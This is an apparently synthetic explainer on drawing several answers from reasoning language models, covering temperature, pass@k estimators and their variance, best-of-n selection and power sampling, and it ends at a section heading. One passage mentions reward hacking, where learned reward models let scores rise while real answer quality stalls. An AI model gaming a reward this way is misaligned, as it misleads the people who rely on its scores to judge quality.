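# Independent sampling, pass@k and best-of-n: drawing and choosing among several answers from a reasoning language model

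## What it means to sample an answer from a language model

Repeated sampling means putting one question to a language model many times and collecting the answers, which usually differ. Researchers use it to measure how well a model solves problems in mathematics, programming and science, and engineers use it to get better answers from a model without retraining it. Drawing the answers separately, so that none influences another, is called independent sampling. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Best-of-n is a procedure that draws n answers and returns the one to which a second model, the reward model, gives the highest score. A high pass@k requires only that a right answer is likely to appear among the k, but best-of-n also relies on the reward model, which can make mistakes, to pick it out.

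### Drawing an answer token by token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To continue the text, the software picks one of these words, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text to get new probabilities. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

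With large models, practitioners usually have the software pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The software could instead always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt would then give the same text every time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, practitioners avoid this with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Before sampling, they often adjust the probabilities through a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely token, so at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so at 10 those of the four words all lie between 0.23 and 0.27.

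Two draws from the original four probabilities pick the same word only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Once the first words differ, the model is continuing two different texts, and the probabilities for everything after them differ as well. For a complete answer $y$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, written in response to a prompt $x$, the probability is the product of the steps:

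$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A *sample*, or attempt, is one complete text drawn from the model, including its reasoning. Samples hundreds of tokens long usually contain enough uncertain steps that two drawn for the same problem will hardly ever match word for word. They may still give the same final answer, since many different texts can end in the same number. The letter $p$ stands for the probability that one sample answers a given problem correctly, which is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over all texts $y$ that do so. Its value depends on the model, prompt and temperature, and can vary enormously from one problem to the next.

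### Reasoning models

Much of the recent work on repeated sampling concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. One sample from such a model is all of that text, including any guesses it discards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" straight away and then interprets each line to fit that answer. The reasoning model goes through the lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "coffee bean".

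Sampling is also used to train these models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew 16 answers to each training question, scored them and adjusted the model so that answers scoring above their group's average became more probable. The company trained one version in this way alone, and its average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer during training.

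A long chain of reasoning uses inference-time compute, which is the computation a model performs while answering rather than during training. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish two ways of using it. Serial scaling lets the model write one longer answer, while parallel scaling draws several answers side by side and selects among them. The two can be combined, for example by drawing 64 samples from a reasoning model and choosing among them.

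### Checkers and reward models

Someone who draws twenty answers to a question still has to tell the good ones from the bad. A *checker* is a procedure that marks an answer right or wrong. For a computer program, it can be a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For a proof in a formal language such as Lean, it is a proof checker, which verifies each logical step. For an exam question, it is usually an answer key. Unlike unit tests and proof checkers, an answer key exists only if somebody already knows the answer, so it can be used to grade a model on last year's contest but can't help a person with an unsolved question.

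A *reward model* is a learned model that gives an answer a score meant to track its quality. It needs no answer key or tests, so it works on almost any question, including a request for advice or a short story. But it makes mistakes, because its scores rest on patterns in its training examples. The word "verifier" can confuse newcomers because papers use it for different things. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a trained model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, which is a reward model in the sense used here. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "automatic verifiers" to mean unit tests and the Lean proof checker.

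The training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* uses both kinds of judge. For mathematics, the model had to put its final result in a fixed format, and a simple rule compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, software ran the code against test cases. General requests can't be tested this way, so the team trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging which answer in each pair was better. The team deliberately did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the score rises while the true quality of the answers stays flat or falls.

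### A way to generate, a measurement and a way to choose

Independent sampling, also called vanilla sampling, generates each answer from the same prompt and settings, without showing the model any other attempt. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe the answers in statistical terms as independent and identically distributed. This excludes asking the model to correct a failed attempt, and any search in which early failures steer later tries. Even after ten failures, the eleventh attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ as the first. Independent sampling also doesn't include a rule for what to do with the answers. A single draw doesn't need one, because the user gets that answer.

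Pass@k is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of k samples is correct. In practice, evaluators draw more than k samples and compute pass@k from the share that are correct, which makes the figure less noisy. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports pass@8 on a condensed-matter physics benchmark and an average over eight runs on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. Both figures involve eight draws, but a problem solved in only one of them gets full credit under pass@8 and one eighth of the credit in an average.

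Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, interpret pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. A programmer who has the tests can do the same by generating k programs, running them all and keeping one that passes. Pass@k is then the rate at which this method succeeds. Someone using an autocomplete tool has no tests and wants a single suggestion, so they can't achieve that rate. Brown and colleagues call pass@k *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, and distinguish it from *precision*, the ability to identify that sample.

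Best-of-n is a way to choose. Given n samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a reward model $r$, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

Yano and colleagues divide the success of best-of-n into a generation step, which has to put at least one right answer among the candidates, and a selection step, in which the best-scoring right answer has to outscore the best-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n can therefore never be right more often than pass@k with k equal to n, and how far it falls short depends on the scorer. Chen and colleagues solved 37.7% of their test problems with one sample each from a code-writing model named Codex-S. With 100 samples per problem, unit tests found a working program for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model solved only 44.5%. That score is cruder than a trained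 reward model, so these results are weak evidence of how good best-of-n can get, but they show that a scorer can fail to select many of the right answers among the candidates. Best-of-n also returns an answer even when all n candidates are wrong.

### How the three ideas developed

The measurement came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into C++ and reported a "success rate at B", the share of tasks on which their system found an acceptable program within B trials. Allowing 100 trials raised the rate from about 25% to 44.7%, but the system searched in descending order of probability, so the trials were not independent samples. In 2021 Chen and colleagues credited the metric to that work, called it pass@k, and applied it to random samples from OpenAI's Codex, which solved 28.8%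 of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Later that year Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and returned the one that a learned scorer ranked highest. This improved results roughly as much as using a model thirty times larger. In 2024 Brown and colleagues increased the number of independent samples to 10,000 per problem, and a small model went from solving 0.02% of one set of contest programming problems to solving 7.1%. Reasoning models reached a wide public that September, when OpenAI presented o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with a single sample per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

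### Two problems to carry through

Two invented problems illustrate the differences. On problem A, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its samples are spread over many different wrong answers, each rare. On problem B, the model is right 2% of the time. Success rates on real problems vary at least this widely. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which a single sample from Codex succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest is to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string.

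For a user who draws once, only $p$ matters, and on problem A that user is more likely to get the popular mistake than the right answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k draws is a success. It doesn't depend on whether the wrong answers agree, so forty copies of the popular mistake affect it the same way as forty different wrong answers. Under pass@k, A and B differ only in how many draws it takes for a success to become likely.

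Wrong answers matter a great deal under best-of-n. On problem A, the model keeps making the same tempting mistake in different wordings, each with its own score. If the reward model rates that line of argument highly, further draws may only add more convincing versions of it. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and uses no scorer, tends to settle on the same mistake. On problem B, the mistakes need not have anything in common, but there are on average 49 wrong samples for every right one, and a single inflated score among them is enough to make best-of-n return a wrong answer.

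## Independent sampling and single-attempt accuracy

### From logits to a token

At each step of an answer, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the token is to come next. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature enters as a divisor of the logits. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard formula, which for a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ and a temperature $T$ reads:

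$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one.

Most sampling software then discards the unlikely tokens. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. (This threshold is unrelated to $p$, the probability of a correct answer.) With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the example already reach 0.91, so the software drops the third and rescales the others to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. *Breaking the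 Overscaling Curse* (2026) uses typical settings for a reasoning model, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a top-k of 20.

Truncation gives little protection at very high temperatures, because the probabilities become so even that thousands of poor tokens fit under the threshold. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using top-p truncation correctly answered 74% of a set of algebra word problems at a temperature of 1, and none at 10.

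As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely token takes all of the probability, and sampling turns into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't always return the most probable whole answer. Suppose a model can give only three answers: "No, never" with probability 0.40, "Yes, always" with 0.30 and "Yes, sometimes" with 0.30. The first word is "Yes" with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends up with an answer of probability 0.30, although "No, never" is more probable. To be certain of finding the most probable answer, the software would have to search the possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

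Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, although in theory it should give the same text every time. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly equal logits is higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most commercial interfaces either don't let users fix the random seed or don't reproduce outputs after changes to their infrastructure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Even at a temperature of zero, the standard deviation of the overall score across runs exceeded 1.5 percentage points.

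### Estimating pass@1

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If the set has $M$ problems and $p_i$ is the model's success probability on problem $i$, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

An evaluator cannot observe $p_i$ directly, so they estimate it as $c_i/N$, where $c_i$ is the number of correct answers among $N$ samples for problem $i$. Averaging these fractions over the problems gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1 and is equivalent to running the whole test $N$ times and averaging the scores.

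Because the samples are independent, $c_i$ follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of $c_i/N$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/N$. On problem A, where the model is right 30% of the time, 64 samples give a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 64 ≈ 0.0033, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. On problem B, where it is right 2% of the time, the standard deviation is 1.75 points, which is smaller but almost as large as the success rate. Halving either standard deviation requires four times as many samples.

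Averaging over problems reduces the noise further, but popular mathematics benchmarks are small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points to the score of a single run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent sampling alone can't explain the upper end of that range, since it gives a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, on 30 problems. The upper end is more plausibly the gap between the best and worst runs. When the team retested models that other groups had built by further training a small DeepSeek model, the improvements on the 2024 AIME fell within the spread of the original model's runs.

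Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. The papers they surveyed used from one to 64, at temperatures between 0 and 0.7. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) drew 128 samples from one model for each 2024 AIME problem and divided them into 16 groups of eight. The average pass@1 was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between groups. Even when scores are averaged over eight samples per problem, two models that differ by two points on such a test could easily switch ranks if someone repeated it.

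### Accuracy on these problems and on problems like them

Drawing more samples per problem shrinks the error in a model's measured accuracy on the 30 problems of a particular contest towards zero. But people usually treat a benchmark as a sign of how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind. More samples help much less with that, because the 30 problems might happen to be easier or harder for the model than most.

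Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use a formula from survey statistics to calculate how much extra samples are worth for this purpose. A pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers, because members of a household tend to resemble each other. Samples for the same problem resemble each other in a similar way because they share that problem's difficulty.

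Let $s$ be the model's average success rate over all problems of the kind. Pick a problem at random, draw $n$ samples, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Each $Y_i$ has variance $s(1-s)$. The samples are independent once the problem is fixed, but they share its success probability $p$, so across randomly chosen problems any two of them have a covariance equal to the variance of $p$. Dividing by $s(1-s)$ gives their correlation:

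$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{s(1-s)}$$

If all problems are equally hard, $\rho$ is 0. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, $\rho$ is 1. The variance of the fraction correct adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, and divides the total by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\right) = \frac{n\,s(1-s) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,s(1-s)}{n^2} = \frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

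Had each sample come from a different random problem, the variance would have been $s(1-s)/n$. The $n$ samples are therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

samples on separate problems. As $n$ grows, this effective sample count approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ from the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. On grade-school mathematics, it was 0.47 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.41 for one with 70 billion. On harder competition problems, it was 0.48 and 0.61, respectively. The ceilings are therefore between 1.6 and 2.5, so 10,000 samples on one problem give about as much information about the model's general accuracy as single samples on two problems. These are 2024 models without reasoning training, but the results from *Stepwise Think-Critique* point to a similar value.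 If all 30 AIME problems had been equally hard for its model, the standard deviation between groups of eight would have been about 2.9 points instead of 2.0, and the difference implies a $\rho$ of roughly 0.5.

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a 30-problem test when $s$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5.

| Samples per problem | Error for these 30 problems | Error for problems of this kind |
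|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.5 |

Testing 60 problems of this kind with one sample each would also give an error of 6.5 points. An evaluator who wants to measure general accuracy should therefore use most of the budget to test more problems.

The ceiling of $1/\rho$ applies only to the right-hand column. It applies per problem, so a test with 500 problems is still far more informative than one with 30. It doesn't limit how precisely someone can measure $p$ for a single problem, or the chance that one of many samples is right. It also doesn't mean that repeated samples influence each other. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with a small Llama model and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem after accounting for the problem's difficulty.

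When two models answer the same problems, a hard problem tends to lower both scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out in the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of such differences into a part from the choice of problems and a part from random sampling, and finds that the sampling part is typically larger. Repeated runs are therefore well worth doing when comparing two models. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

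### What temperature does to accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much temperature affects pass@1. Wu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy hardly changed on any of five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions for four recent open models, and the share of complete answers differed by less than half a percentage point. Those questions tested factual recall, so the result is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning.

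Hochlehnert and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between temperatures of 0 and 1 and by up to 8% between top-p settings, even after averaging over several runs. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Higher temperatures may help because greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop, where it repeats the same passage until it runs out of space. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reported this looping in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with weights compressed to two bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the looping and increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way had an accuracy of 16–17% at both temperatures and looped or ran out of space almost every time.

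Some reported effects are too small to count as evidence. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1, and takes them as a sign that moderate randomness helps. Each figure comes from 156 trials, so the best and worst settings differ by four correct answers, and the standard error of each figure is about 3.7 percentage points.

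Average accuracy can also stay flat as the temperature rises while success rates on individual problems change a great deal. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding gives the right answer, the success rate starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises; if it gives a wrong answer, the rate starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Raising the temperature thus produces fewer right answers on some questions and more on others, and these changes can roughly cancel out in the average.

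### Sampling at several temperatures

Because the peak lies at different temperatures for different questions, a user who draws many samples might do better by spreading them across several temperatures. Wu and colleagues tested this on four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures, added one greedy answer, and counted a question as solved if any of these was right. The share of questions solved was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6.

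That comparison gives the mixed method twelve times as many samples. To check whether the extra samples alone could explain the gain, the team drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature from one model on the 2025 AIME. After an AI judge discarded correct answers with invalid reasoning, the additional samples solved no new problems, while spreading the samples over several temperatures gained 6.7 points, or two of the 30 problems. Some of the evidence that particular problems need particular temperatures is weaker. In the team's case study, the model solved a problem about the zeros of a function twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 about 13% of the time.

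Orly and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of samples. The best possible mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but most of that advantage disappeared once they chose the single temperature to suit the number of samples. If two questions have their highest success rates at different temperatures, the user can split the samples evenly between those two temperatures or draw them all at a compromise in between. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise, and most questions have a high enough success rate over a wide range of temperatures that the difference is smaller than that. An even spread over temperatures did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune the temperature.

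These gains are all in the chance that at least one of many samples is right, and Wu and colleagues used answer keys and tests to identify correct samples. Mixing temperatures doesn't help a user who draws only one sample, because picking a temperature at random gives the average accuracy across those temperatures, which can't exceed the accuracy at the best one.

### Power sampling

A low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the distribution over whole answers instead. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw an answer $y$ with probability

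$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The model that could answer "No, never", "Yes, always" or "Yes, sometimes" shows how power sampling differs from a low temperature. With $\alpha = 2$, power sampling squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises the chance of "No, never" from 40% to 47%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the first word, which lowers that chance to 31%. Power sampling favours an opening with a few very likely continuations over one with many mediocre continuations, while low temperature does the opposite. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the power distribution for the next token is exactly the low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on all possible continuations.

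No one can compute that factor or the sum in the formula, because there are too many possible texts. Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour texts with a higher probability under the model. After ten such attempts, it moves to the next block. On competition mathematics, the method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

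Karan and Du compared the results with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their single-attempt accuracies (%) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with $\alpha = 4$ and the matching temperature of 0.25.

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
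| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling recovered 25.2 of the 28.9 points that reinforcement learning added, without training or a reward. But sampling at a low temperature alone recovered 19.4 of them with almost no extra computation. Power sampling's advantage over GRPO in programming is also less impressive because the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics problems.

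These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), which stresses the importance of task rewards, points out that if reinforcement learning did only this, better sampling could replace much of the training, and the gains would level off at the original model's capabilities.

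In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the power distribution itself explains the gains in accuracy. They found that the available algorithms don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation, and mostly search for texts to which the model assigns high probability. One such algorithm, Power-SMC, extends several partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. It scored 70.6% on MATH500 with a Qwen base model. A much simpler method, which wrote 16 answers at once and copied the four most probable every 64 tokens, scored 70.0%. Low temperature alone scored 63.1%.

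The team also trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. An instruction-tuned Qwen model trained this way scored 3 points higher in mathematics and 6 points higher in science than with low-temperature sampling. For a smaller Phi model, the gain in mathematics was 2 points, less than Power-SMC achieved. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers. A text's probability is a product of numbers below one, so short texts tend to have higher probabilities, and faithful sharpening favors them.

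Sharpening can also lower accuracy when a user combines several samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) took eight ordinary samples per problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each sample as power sampling would. The weighting lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a small Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the model's 21.5% with a single sample. In one setting that the team examined closely, the weighting raised the average share of probability on correct answers from 43% to 46%, which should help someone who draws once. But it raised the share of the strongest wrong answer even more, and on average that answer overtook the right one. The experiment reweighted ordinary samples rather than drawing new ones from the power distribution, so it doesn't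 show that power sampling lowers single-attempt accuracy.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that the fault comes from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. A right answer may have many different derivations, each fairly improbable, and sharpening then favours a wrong answer with one very probable derivation. They instead add up the probabilities of all the derivations that lead to each final answer, then sharpen the totals. They report better results than standard power sampling in mathematics and programming, with a small fraction of the computation. The method still depends on the right answer being the most common one. On problem A, where the right answer has a probability of 30% and the tempting mistake 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling lowers the right answer's probability to 24%.

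## What pass@k measures and how it is estimated

### From one problem to a benchmark

If one sample solves a problem with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. Because the samples are independent, $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is the chance that this doesn't happen:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

On problem A, where $p$ is 0.3, eight samples all fail with probability $0.7^8 \approx 0.058$, so pass@8 is 0.942. On problem B, where $p$ is 0.02, pass@8 is 0.149.

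For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of these values over the problems. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the order of applying the formula and averaging matters. A benchmark of problems A and B has a pass@8 of 0.546. Averaging the two success rates to 0.16 first and then applying the formula would give 0.752. That is too high because most of the successes beyond the first fall on problem A, where they don't count.

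### Estimating pass@k from a pool of samples

The most direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw $k$ samples per problem and report the share of problems with at least one success, as Kulal and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues found this too noisy, so they drew 200 samples per problem and used the same samples to estimate pass@k for values of $k$ up to 100.

Suppose the pool for a problem has $N$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, and someone picks $k$ of them at random without putting any back. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{N-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers. The chance that the selection includes a right answer is therefore

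$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If two of eight samples are correct and $k=4$, there are 70 possible selections of four samples, and 15 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1-15/70 \approx 0.786$. If the pool has fewer than $k$ wrong answers, every selection includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Any fixed selection of $k$ samples from the pool, such as the first $k$, consists of $k$ independent draws from the model, so it contains a right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The estimator is the share of all such selections that contain a right answer, so its expected value is the average of their probabilities, which is also $1-(1-p)^k$.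 This holds even though the selections overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of selections with only wrong answers is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{N-k}\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\binom{N}{c}p^c(1-p)^{N-c} = (1-p)^k\sum_{c=0}^{N-k}\binom{N-k}{c}p^c(1-p)^{N-k-c} = (1-p)^k$$

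The second sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with $N-k$ draws, so it equals 1.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that pass@k has no unbiased estimator when the pool contains fewer than $k$ samples. The expected value of any quantity calculated from $N$ independent right-or-wrong results is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, while $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$. An evaluator with eight samples per problem can estimate pass@100 only by assuming something about how success rates are distributed.

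The binomial coefficients become enormous. With 200 samples and $k=100$, the denominator has 59 digits, and with 10,000 samples and $k=5{,}000$ it has more than 3,000, far beyond what ordinary floating-point numbers can hold. Software avoids this by cancelling the common factors first. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, prints the usual code, which returns 1 if $N-c<k$ and otherwise computes

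$$1-\prod_{i=N-c+1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

Every factor lies between 0 and 1, and there are only $c$ of them. In the example with eight samples, the factors are $1-4/7$ and $1-4/8$. Their product is 0.214, so the estimate is again $1-0.214=0.786$.

### Why the simpler formula is too low

Substituting $c/N$ for $p$ in the definition gives a biased estimate, $1-(1-c/N)^k$. For two correct samples out of eight and $k=4$, it equals $1-0.75^4 \approx 0.684$, about ten percentage points lower than the unbiased estimate.

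The plug-in formula corresponds to drawing $k$ samples from the pool and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same wrong answer can then come up twice, and a repeat gives no new chance of success. The bias also follows from the convexity of $(1-x)^k$. When $c/N$ is too low, the estimated chance of total failure rises by more than it falls when $c/N$ is too high by the same amount. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of total failure on average, even though the errors in $c/N$ cancel out.

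If an evaluator repeatedly drew eight samples for problem A and computed pass@8 with the plug-in formula, the results would average 0.838 instead of the true 0.942. Chen and colleagues found that some of this gap remains even when the pool has more than $5k$ samples. The gap shrinks as the pool grows, so a team can appear to have a better model just because it drew more samples.

### How noisy the estimate is

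An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single problem. Milletarì and Kundu give its exact variance. Let $q=1-p$, and let $h_r$ be the probability that two random selections of $k$ samples from the pool have exactly $r$ in common. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \left(\sum_{r=0}^{k} h_r\,q^{2k-r}\right) - q^{2k}, \qquad h_r = \binom{k}{r}\binom{N-k}{k-r}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Selections that share many samples tend to succeed or fail together, so averaging over them removes little noise. If $N$ equals $k$, there is only one selection, so the estimate is either 0 or 1 and its variance is $q^k(1-q^k)$. This is the noisy method of Kulal and colleagues. When $N$ is much larger than $k$, two selections rarely overlap, and the variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

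For pass@8 on problem B, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.36 with 8 samples, 0.25 with 16 and 0.17 with 32. The true value is 0.149, so the estimate for this one problem is very imprecise even with 32 samples. For the average over 30 similar problems, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points with 8 samples per problem and 3.2 with 32.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends a pool of two to four times $k$ answers. For pools of this size, it calculates a worst-case 95% margin of error of 1.4 to 2.0 points on a benchmark of 974 programming problems. On a 30-problem contest, the margin would be about 8 to 11 points. Actual errors are usually smaller, since a model may have no chance of solving the hardest problems, and the estimate for those problems is then always 0.

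The estimate can be 0 even when the model has some chance of solving the problem. For problem B, all eight samples are wrong 85% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 for every $k$ up to 8. Milletarì and Kundu add that the standard error is usually estimated by putting $c/N$ in place of $p$ in the variance formula, which also gives 0 in this case and makes the result look perfectly certain.

### What the estimate assumes

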